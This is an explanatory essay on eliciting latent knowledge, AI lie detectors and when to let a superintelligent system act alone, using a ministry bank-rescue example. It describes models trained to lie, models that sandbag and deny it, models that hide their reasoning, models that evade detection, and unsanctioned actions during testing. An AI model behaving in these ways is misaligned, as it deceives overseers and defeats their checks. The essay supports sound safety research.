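*Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* explains the standard example, in which an AI protects a diamond in a vault by operating traps and other defences that can stop a robber, while people watch the vault through cameras. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show after each possible series of actions. A planning program then picks actions whose forecast looks good. Some actions would interfere with the cameras so that they showed a safe diamond whatever had happened in the vault. To forecast that picture, a good predictor has to account for the interference,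 so in some sense it "knows" that the picture is false.

People would like to ask the system, "Is the diamond still there?" Developers can train it to answer by rewarding answers that people judge to be right, but two very different ways of answering would earn the full reward.

| What happened | What the camera shows | The truth | What a person would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defences worked | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
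| The robber took the diamond and somebody faked the picture | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* calls a system that reports the truth a **direct translator**, and one that reports what a person would conclude a **human simulator**. The two systems give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so people can't use their judgements to tell them apart.

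A human simulator has learned to answer with what people would conclude rather than what it believes, and it may do this without trying to deceive anyone. Suppose the ministry trains its system on banks whose accounts auditors have checked, and then asks about an insolvent bank whose managers have fooled the auditors. A direct translator would report the insolvency, but a human simulator would say that the bank is solvent even if it had detected the fraud.

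Developers can narrow the gap by installing better cameras, or by staging thefts during training so that they know the right answer even when the camera image is false. Each measure lets people judge more cases correctly, but a superintelligent system will probably still know things that people can't judge correctly.

Developers can also try to design rewards that favour the direct translator. A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the picture looks the same, even if the truth differs, so one proposal is to reward systems whose answers vary more. The Alignment Research Center describes how this can fail. The system could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider consistent with the picture. It would then sometimes say "No", regardless of whether the diamond had gone.

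### A proof that correct feedback is not enough

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) stated this worry as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it gives what the system considers most likely. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman may call a player offside honestly but not truthfully.

Honest answers and true answers are the same if a system is capable enough and has enough information to identify the right answer. Rewarding true answers would then reward honesty, provided that the judge always knew the truth. If the judge makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, any system that earns the highest possible reward must be dishonest, because repeating those mistakes earns more reward than correcting them.

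The main theorem assumes that the judge makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, and that the training method might produce any system that performs perfectly in training. Under these assumptions, the method might produce a system that reports the judge's opinion instead of its own.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate their framework with a weather reporter, an AI that reads a station's measurements and answers questions about the weather. Slightly adapted, the example also shows how the proof works:

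1. During training the wind gauge works, so a judge who relies on it marks every answer about the wind correctly.
2. The system could have either of two goals, to state the real wind or to state what the judge will conclude. In every training case, the same answer achieves both.
3. Imagine a system that pursues the second goal with perfect skill in all circumstances. It gets full marks, so a method that looks only at marks has no reason to reject it.
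4. After training, the gauge jams at "no wind" during a gale. The system learns of the fault and can infer from the other measurements that the wind is strong. It still answers "no wind", because that is what the judge will conclude from the gauge.

More correct feedback of the same kind would not help, because all of it would fit both goals. A proper scoring rule would not help either, because scoring an answer requires knowing the true outcome, and the rule rewards honesty only while somebody is scoring. The ministry also wants honest answers to questions that nobody will ever be able to score.

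The word "impossibility" makes the result sound stronger than it is. The theorem shows that training might produce a human simulator, but not how likely that is. Real training methods favour some of the systems that get full marks over others, since some are easier to learn. If the honest system were the easier one, training might produce it nearly every time. Nobody has shown that it is, and *Prizes for ELK proposals* raises the opposite concern, that a simple search for a way to answer people's questions would find the human simulator. The theorem covers only training that depends on behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model.

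The theorem makes the problem look easier than it is because it assumes that the system and its developers describe the world using the same variables. A superintelligent system might understand bank failures through concepts that no official has. It would then be unclear what would count as an honest answer to "is this bank solvent?"

### The reply from the Scientist AI team

Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to systems without goals of their own, such as Scientist AI, LawZero's proposed predictor. A predictor with no goals can still learn to forecast human opinion instead of fact.

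In their safety case, Bengio and colleagues, including Francis Rhys Ward, one of the theorem's authors, answer the general problem but not the theorem itself. Their design records claims separately from facts, so officials can ask about solvency itself, which is a different question from what an auditor would say. During training, the predictor also has to estimate whether each claim is true, so it practises judging facts that nobody has measured. When it gives reasons for a conclusion, the probabilities it assigns them must be consistent with one another, and training penalises reasons that don't support the conclusion.

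They concede that this does not fully solve the problem. The predictor might hold information in a form it can't put into words, so that information might never show up in its explanations. But they argue that their safety bound doesn't require a full solution, because a predictor that misused such information to cause serious harm would have to make many coordinated errors.

In an earlier talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said that with enough data and computing power, people should be able to trust the system when it confidently says something is true or false, though it might answer "unknown" when it does know. Asked what might go wrong, he said he couldn't completely rule out that the meaning of statements about unobserved facts would drift.

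That possibility seems to bring back the ambiguity in the theorem. "The bank is solvent" appears in the training data as a fact only where somebody has established it. A predictor could learn to interpret the sentence as "a thorough investigation would find the bank solvent", which would fit every such record but be wrong about exactly those frauds that no investigation would uncover. Bengio suggests testing whether the predictor uses statements the same way as an ordinary language model. That could catch a large shift in meaning, but an ordinary model is a poor guide to facts it can't work out.

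### Detectors that read a model's internal activity

While a language model writes, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. A **probe** is a small classifier that developers train on these lists, for example to tell lies from honest answers. If a system knows that a borrower forged its accounts and says otherwise, a good probe might reveal the lie without anyone checking the accounts.

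Testing a probe requires a model that says one thing and believes another, which is hard to arrange. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the sentence by reflex. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie or hide things, and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

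They therefore trained 13 models of their own, whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief. One believed that its user was a woman. It chose the feminine verb form when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, but when asked directly about the user's gender, it denied knowing, although it had written in its reasoning that it did.

The researchers compared how well detectors caught these trained lies with how well they caught lies that the original models told on instruction. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified as honest, so guessing scores 0.50.

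| Detector | Lies told on instruction | Lies instilled by training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The detectors failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues instructed a model to hide the user's gender, rather than training it to, the "did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85, so the training itself seems to have weakened the probe. The other two detectors did badly even when the model was only instructed, which suggests that they couldn't detect this kind of lie however it arose.

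A fourth detector, an AI judge that read the models' written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. That score overstates how well the judge works, because the researchers had selected for models that put their hidden beliefs in writing. Future systems may write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning.

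One encouraging trend was that all four detectors worked better on more capable models, across 31 models of widely varying size. But the researchers measured this only for lies the models were instructed to tell. They conclude that detectors may be useful as one auditing tool among several, but can't yet support a confident claim about what a model believes.

### What the probes were detecting

A probe can also score well by detecting something that merely accompanies lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on models that answered factual questions, first as an ordinary assistant and then in a role such as a committed flat-earther. It scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true answer as more truthful than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

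On one model, the "did you lie?" probe scored 0.90. In that test, though, every false answer followed an instruction to play a role and every true answer followed an ordinary instruction, so the probe could succeed by detecting which instruction was given. When the researchers put both kinds of answer after the role-play instruction, the score fell to 0.33, which is worse than guessing.

A further test suggested one reason. The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets. The probes compared "(13)", which is right but breaks the formatting rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. On such problems, nearly all the older probes tended to rate the wrong answer as more truthful. They had apparently learned to detect obedience, which usually goes with honesty in their training examples.

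The researchers then built a probe whose training included cases where the model had been told to answer wrongly. It scored 0.976 on the harder role-play test, so better training data can fix a known confusion, but unknown ones are likely to remain. On another model, the "did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three of the researchers' tests for particular confusions, yet scored only 0.17 on the harder role-play test.

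Wording can also mislead a probe. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied models that said "I do not know the answer", sometimes truthfully and sometimes about hazardous questions they could answer. The lies and the honest denials used the same words, so they differed only in whether the model knew the answer. The researchers looked for a pattern in the activations that separates questions a model can answer from questions nobody can. This pattern distinguished the lies from the honest denials on two of four models and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth.

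The study also tested six detectors on its wider collection of lies, with each set to raise false alarms on only 1% of honest answers. The best result for any detector on any model was catching 47% of the lies. Suppose a rescue plan contains 1,000 statements and ten of them are lies. A detector that good would catch about five lies, miss about five, and raise about ten false alarms. The officials would have about 15 statements to investigate, but they couldn't assume that the other 985 were all honest.

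Methods for detecting and reducing dishonesty have worked better on models that were not made dishonest for an experiment. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests but sometimes answer correctly. A model shown its own answers as if another model had written them detected falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model did. Probes trained on unrelated facts also detected them fairly well. Training one model to be honest about other subjects raised the share of relevant facts it revealed over ten attempts from 26% to 73%.

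No method removed the false answers entirely, but the study shows that knowledge a model has learned to suppress can be quite easy to recover. The researchers, however, knew which subjects the developers had censored, and they had an uncensored model to supply the facts. The ministry's officials might not know which subjects to ask a superintelligent adviser about, and there might be no other source for the answers.

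### Translating internal activity into text

A probe answers one question that somebody has chosen in advance. A tool that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary language could also reveal things that nobody thought to ask about. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built such a tool from two copies of the model under study:

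1. The first copy receives a list of activations and writes a description of it in words.
2. The second copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers.
3. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

Anthropic used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers supported these findings with other methods. In another test, AI investigators with the tool did better than those without it at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

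However, the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. A description could include a false detail as long as the second copy still reconstructed the numbers well. If the tool produced the description "expects the bank to fail" for the ministry's system, officials would need further evidence before relying on it.

The need for ways to look inside models is growing. In December 2026 Lindsey reported that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, had shifted from trying to understand them fully over the long term towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that more of models' thinking goes unwritten, so people may catch fewer problems by reading what models write. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect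 activations directly. Another reason is that investigations of incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

Developers might go further and train a system until its detectors stop finding lies. The detector would then become one more judge, and a version of the theorem's problem would return, because a system that had stopped lying would get the same marks as one whose lies the detector missed. Von Klinski and colleagues cite work by Cundy and Gleave on training with lie detectors, which can lead to either honesty or evasion. Cooney and colleagues didn't train their models to evade detection, so their figures may be optimistic for a system under that pressure. Keeping some detectors out of training would at least leave the ministry with an independent check.

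### Answers with nothing false in them

Even a perfect lie detector would catch only statements that the system believes to be false. Suppose the ministry's system knows four facts in favour of rescuing the bank and six against, but mentions only the four in favour. The officials then approve the rescue without having been told a lie.

The officials can partly protect themselves by asking direct questions. If they ask, "Do you know of any strong reason not to do this?", the system must either mention the six facts or say something false, which a detector might catch. This works best if they ask broad questions every time, because they can't ask about a specific fact they don't suspect exists. But the system can still answer a broad question with a true but minor reason and leave out the rest.

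Direct questions are less useful against a system that doesn't try its hardest. Some of the models that Cooney and colleagues trained did worse on mathematics questions in English but answered normally in any other language, and denied this when asked. Both the denial and a deliberately wrong answer are false statements, so a lie detector could in principle catch them. But it would have no false statement to catch if a system handed in a weaker rescue plan without comment.

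If an adviser never looked for a cheaper plan, it could truthfully say that it knew of none. Neither a probe nor a translation tool could find one in its activations, because it would not be there. At most, a tool might pick up signs that the system was holding back. Officials could ask the adviser whether it had done its best, but Cooney and colleagues think developers could probably train a model that was not aware enough of its misaligned goals to report them. An adviser might likewise not be aware enough of its reduced effort to report it.

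Comparing results can reveal reduced effort without relying on what the system says. Asking the same mathematics questions in English and in French, for example, would expose the models that held back in English. The ministry could ask its system to value the loans of banks that failed years ago, describing the work as preparation for a rescue in half the cases and for a closure in the other half. If the system did consistently worse under one description, the officials would have evidence that it was holding back. If it valued 60% of the loans accurately under one description and 50% under the other, the ministry would need roughly 390 loans under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, assuming independent valuations and the usual 5% significance level.

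A few failed banks could supply that many loans. But the test would fail if the system recognised that the old cases were a test. The test also can't measure effort on work that nobody knows how to grade, such as a plan for rescuing a large bank.

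## When letting the system act alone would be justified

No test will make the ministry certain that its system is honest and doing its best, so if it waits for certainty, it will never let the system run a rescue alone. But if it ignores its doubts, it may lose something it can't get back. How much doubt the ministry should accept depends on what it would gain from letting the system act alone and what it could lose.

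### Comparing the gain with the added risk

Suppose that letting the system act, instead of only advising, would bring an extra benefit G. It would also add r to the chance of an irrecoverable loss of size L, such as permanently losing control of the country's banks. Independent action is then worth it only if

G > r × L.

If letting the system act alone would bring a gain worth 1% of what is at stake, doing so is justified only if it adds less than one percentage point to the chance of losing everything. Only the added chance counts, because relying on advice is also dangerous. If advice alone already carried a 2% chance of that loss, the total would have to stay below 3%. A ministry that signs whatever its adviser proposes already bears much of the risk of a system that acts alone, so the added chance may be small for that ministry. This is more a reason to worry about the advice than to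 let the system act without a signature.

Suppose again that the system would raise the bank's chance of survival from 70% to 85% by carrying out the rescue itself, and that a failure would cost 10 billion (all sums here are invented). Letting the system act is then worth 1.5 billion on average. If a misaligned system with the ministry's credentials could permanently seize a banking system worth 10 trillion, the ministry should accept an added chance of no more than 0.015%, or about one in 6,700. But if the system could reach only one account holding 2 billion, and that limit held, the ministry would break even at a 75% chance of losing the whole account. Limiting what the system can destroy may therefore help the ministry more than trying to prove that it is safe.

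The formula also allows too much risk for anyone who dislikes large losses. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions that American guidelines for cost-benefit analysis set people's risk aversion at 1.4 on a standard scale. By the usual calculation for that scale, a 1% gain in wealth justifies only about a 0.26% chance of losing 90% of it, while comparing average outcomes would allow about 1.1%.

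Even if letting the system act passes the test, waiting may be better. Suppose the gain from letting it act is 1% of what is at stake, spread evenly over 20 years, and the added risk is 0.8 percentage points. That passes the test, but if another year of research would halve the risk, waiting that year would forgo 0.05% of what is at stake and avoid an expected loss of 0.4%. The ministry could still hand over power after waiting, whereas it couldn't reverse a handover once it had lost control.

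Waiting is less valuable if the ministry would learn nothing in the meantime or if the situation is getting worse. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, thinks giving up or greatly delaying some benefits of superintelligence should be an option. But the benefits he cares most about are help with making later systems safe and help with dealing with reckless developers. Without that help, he warns, staying safe by forgoing the benefits of superintelligence may not last.

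### What a good record can show

The ministry can use past bank failures to estimate the gain, but it has much less evidence about the added risk. If a system completes n similar, independent tasks without a disaster, officials can be 95% confident that the chance of a disaster is below about 3/n per task. They would need 300 rescues without a disaster to show that the chance was below 1%, and 30,000 to show that it was below one in 10,000, far more than a ministry that rescues one large bank a decade will ever have.

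Smaller tasks are more plentiful, but they are much better at revealing carelessness than bad intentions. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that the system is careless and botches one task in 100. They also think there is a 10% chance that it is misaligned and will behave perfectly until it has enough access to take over. After 1,000 flawless tasks, the chance that it is careless falls to about one in 200,000. The chance that it is misaligned rises slightly, to 11%, because a misaligned system would also have completed every task flawlessly.

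A huge number of harmless runs can also be misleading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts from testing and training. The search found only the four known break-ins to real outside systems, or about one in 120 million transcripts. But the first pass found possible signs of internet access in only 9.2 million transcripts, so in most of the others the model probably had no way to reach a real system. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, where Mythos 5 did have access, it took unsanctioned action in about a fifth of its runs. An earlier, narrower search by Anthropic had also missed one of the four cases.

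The dangerous situations may be very rare. RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, thinks it about 90% likely that today's systems do roughly what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs, and about 80% likely that this will remain true up to the first superintelligences. He still puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from misalignment above 10%, because of what systems might do on the few remaining inputs. Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed with the last step and thought most of the risk comes from systems that have large unintended goals all the time. Kokotajlo asked whether the first claim would also be true of human slaves, which is a good question because people with no chance of escape may obey nearly every order.

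In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones for related reasons. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests.

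### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A developer estimating the risk has to combine many kinds of evidence. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all their behaviour. It also argues that if a model is misaligned only in some situations, safeguards will probably limit the harm. The report rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

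Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

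The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions.

This is good news about the models of July 2026, but it offers almost no support for letting a superintelligence act alone. A system that is safe because it can't do much harm stops being safe once it can, and a superintelligence could do a great deal of harm. It may also be hard to tell when a system reaches that point. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't use the results to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR's *Review of the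 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Refusing to hand over

Some people would not let a superintelligence act alone at all. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects a superintelligence to pursue goals, and very probably the wrong ones. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build one with anything like today's methods, and considers that risk too high for any gain to justify. MIRI wants governments to prevent anyone from building one, since it doesn't think such a system would be safe even as an adviser.

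Their argument depends on present methods, so it supports delay better than permanent refusal. Anyone who favours permanent refusal also has to weigh the risks that people run without AI. A commenter on *Types of Handoff to AIs* argues that people can't be trusted with ever more powerful weapons in the long run. If the chance of a civilisation-ending war or engineered pandemic were 0.2% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance over 300 years would be about 45%. Compared with that, a small one-off risk from a well-tested system could be worth taking.

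Another commenter on the same draft warned against treating it as reasonable to trust untrustworthy systems just because people probably will. That seems right, because a rival that is about to hand over power recklessly worsens the ministry's options without making the ministry's own system any safer.

In October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to Catholic World News's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. His concern about responsibility would still apply even if the system made fewer mistakes than people, because it is about who answers for the decision. On this view, a system might be allowed to run a bank rescue but not to decide whom to arrest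 for fraud.

An official may sign an arrest order without being able to assess it. If the system were better at such decisions, slow human approval could also lead to deaths. The Pope's rule therefore makes sense only if officials have the time and knowledge to refuse. He seems to recognise part of this problem, since he said that many of the ethical principles are already known but the institutions to put them into practice are missing.

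### Keeping to systems that don't act

Others hope to get most of the benefits without superintelligent agents. Carlsmith lists several ways to try. People could use AI that isn't an agent, or agents that have only narrow abilities, care only about the short term, or run very fast but are only slightly more capable than people. They could also enhance human thinking, for example by running detailed simulations of human brains.

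These options may be slower or more expensive, but the difference matters less when thinking takes up little of the total time. If a drug trial takes three years, designing the drug in an hour instead of a month saves about 3% of the time.

The main difficulty is keeping the system from acting, because any customer can add a scaffold that lets it act, and a rival may do so first. Carlsmith concentrates on making superintelligent agents safe because developers may build them soon, even if avoiding them would have been better. A ministry can keep its own system from acting by controlling the system's credentials, but it can't restrict anyone else's system.

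### Widening the system's authority step by step

The ministry could give the system authority in stages. Tomašev and colleagues propose "graduated authority", in which a new agent works under spending caps and mandatory oversight, and gains freedom as its record improves. For high-stakes work, the agent gets each permission only when needed and loses it when the task ends. If it passes part of the job to another agent, it can pass on only the permissions needed for that part. An automatic cut-off cancels an agent's access if its reputation suddenly drops or a monitor detects suspicious behaviour.

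They also want people to delegate only work whose results somebody can verify. If a task is too hard to check, they should keep splitting it until every part can be checked. The ministry might first let the system pay the insured depositors of one small bank, because auditors can compare every payment with the bank's records. Later it might let the system sell loans up to a fixed value.

Driverless cars show how well letting a system act alone can work. Waymo began with safety drivers in suburban Phoenix, where the roads are simple and the weather is good, and spent more than a decade on development before opening a fully driverless service to the public. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. In November California barred the cars from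 freeways after several entered a construction closure, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). A state can withdraw permission like this because no single crash destroys its ability to do so.

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) gives a formal version for decisions expressed as numbers. The organisation blends the system's recommendation with one from a method it has validated. If the system proposes a rescue of 8 billion, the ministry's own method gives 5 billion, and the system has a weight of 40%, the ministry spends 6.2 billion. The weight changes with the evidence, and the system can't raise it just by reporting more confidence. In simulations, this approach did better overall than five simpler rules, although a rule that quickly fell back on the validated method did best when the AI was persistently poor. The approach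 needs a trustworthy second method, which may not exist for problems that only a superintelligence can solve. Some choices, such as whether to close a bank, also can't be blended.

A record earned step by step can also mislead. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks, and they suggest replacing a single score with separate credentials for each kind of work. An agent then couldn't use a record of paying depositors to get permission to negotiate with creditors. But separate credentials would not expose a system that was behaving well in order to gain access, and each step would give that system more opportunity to do harm. Carlsmith observes that AIs can sabotage a laboratory's computer security more easily if they do most of the security work. The ministry should therefore widen authority only while it could still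 recover from the worst thing the system could do next. At some point, the next step would let the system do harm that the ministry couldn't recover from, and the earlier steps will not have tested how the system behaves with that much authority.

### Deferring under time pressure

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in 2026 that people may have to take that step anyway. He is concerned with the risks of AI development itself, where a developer may have only months before a less careful rival catches up. If nobody can buy more time, he thinks the best option is probably to let AIs do nearly all of the safety research and strategy. He would defer only to systems slightly above the minimum capability needed for this work. He requires several qualities of them:

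- They must not be scheming, which means secretly working against their overseers while appearing loyal.
- They must be corrigible. They must be honest with a designated human group, follow its orders, and let it change them or shut them down.
- They must be wise, with good judgement even on questions where they get little or no feedback.
- They must be competent and really try to do what people want on open-ended, confusing work that nobody can check.
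- They must keep these qualities through huge amounts of work, equivalent to decades of human effort by many copies at once.
- They must be able to make the next generation of systems at least as trustworthy.

He prefers less capable systems because they are easier to oversee and less likely to be scheming undetected. They would also be fast enough. At 20 times human speed, they would do a year of work in 18 days. At 500 times, they would need less than a day, but the extra speed saves little time if people need months to prepare for the handover. The first systems could also spend a long time, by their own standards, considering whether to hand over to more capable ones.

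Greenblatt doesn't require certainty. He guesses that such systems, given a good start and about a month's lead over rivals, would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. But he says that deferring in a rush carries huge risks and that more time would be much better. Deferring has to be weighed against whatever would happen otherwise. If refusing carried a 40% chance of disaster and deferring a 30% chance, deferring would be the better choice, even though the risk would still be terrible.

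The conditions are hardest to verify when there is little time. Greenblatt mostly assumes that somebody has separately ruled out scheming, because a scheming system would pass the behavioural tests he proposes for the other qualities. He is also unsure whether systems only slightly above the minimum capability will exist. If the work requires learning from experience as efficiently as the best human experts, a system that could do it might quickly become far superhuman by learning from much more data. A developer who invokes time pressure may also have helped to create it. His proposal makes most sense as an emergency plan, and a ministry with years to prepare would have little reason to adopt it.

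The AI Futures Project also thinks that handing over trust can be the least bad option. *Types of Handoff to AIs* gives the example of an arms race that people can't escape on their own. Two governments that don't trust each other might also let well-tested AIs enforce a treaty between them. The group forecasts that leaders will hand over trust too early and decisions too late. It describes a period in which AIs run their own data centres and improve themselves, while people still insist on approving decisions that the AIs could make better.

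The second half of that forecast is open to doubt. Keeping decisions with people is a mistake only if the AIs' judgement and aims are good enough, which people may not know. For this reason, the group concedes that such a period might make sense. If leaders can't get the timing right, they should prefer to hand over both trust and decisions too late, because trusting too early could be irreversible, while handing over decisions too late mostly means delay. The exception is when the delay itself could cause an irreversible loss.

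### Who controls the system

A system that faithfully serves its owner can also cause an irrecoverable loss, as a misaligned one can, because it makes its owner more powerful. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people could seize power with AI's help before AI could seize it alone, since a takeover is easier if powerful people take part. A later, wiser superintelligence could not simply restore the balance, because the people who had seized power would control that system.

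A system that only advises can help people who want to abuse power, but one that acts independently helps them more. A finance minister who wanted to bankrupt political opponents with an adviser's plan would still need officials to freeze the accounts, and some of them might refuse or tell a newspaper. An agent that obeyed every order would remove that obstacle. Keeping people in the process can therefore be valuable even when they don't understand the system's plans, because an official who knows nothing about banking can still recognise an illegal order.

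Who gets superintelligent advice matters for the same reason. It could go only to the leaders of AI companies, to influential people in one country, or to almost everyone. If only a small group has it, others may be unable to hold that group to account. For example, a parliament without such an adviser could hardly question a ministry that had one. Wide access is also dangerous, since some users would ask how to make biological weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore recommends spreading access while withholding such knowledge. It also recommends making advanced AI easier for officials to use, because procurement and privacy rules can leave governments with weaker systems than the public has.

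The adviser's character also matters. One system might explain how a politician could stay in office, while another would help only with plans that benefit the public. A system might also flatter its users or press them to question their views. Developers have to decide in advance how it should handle hard cases, such as a president's order that may violate the constitution. A system that refuses too readily gives the company that wrote its rules a veto over an elected government, but one that never refuses gives whoever commands it a staff that will follow any order.

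Such limits may be easiest to agree on before anyone knows who will benefit. Two rival countries might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them, but once one had won the race, it would have no reason to share. The people who decide on a handover may also weigh the risks differently from everyone else. Greenblatt imagines a company leader who prefers a 90% chance of personally building superintelligence, with a 30% chance of AI takeover, to a 20% chance of building it safely. The public would bear the takeover risk and gain little from having that leader build it instead of someone else. The ministry's comparison has the same weakness if the minister who estimates r also expects credit for a successful rescue.
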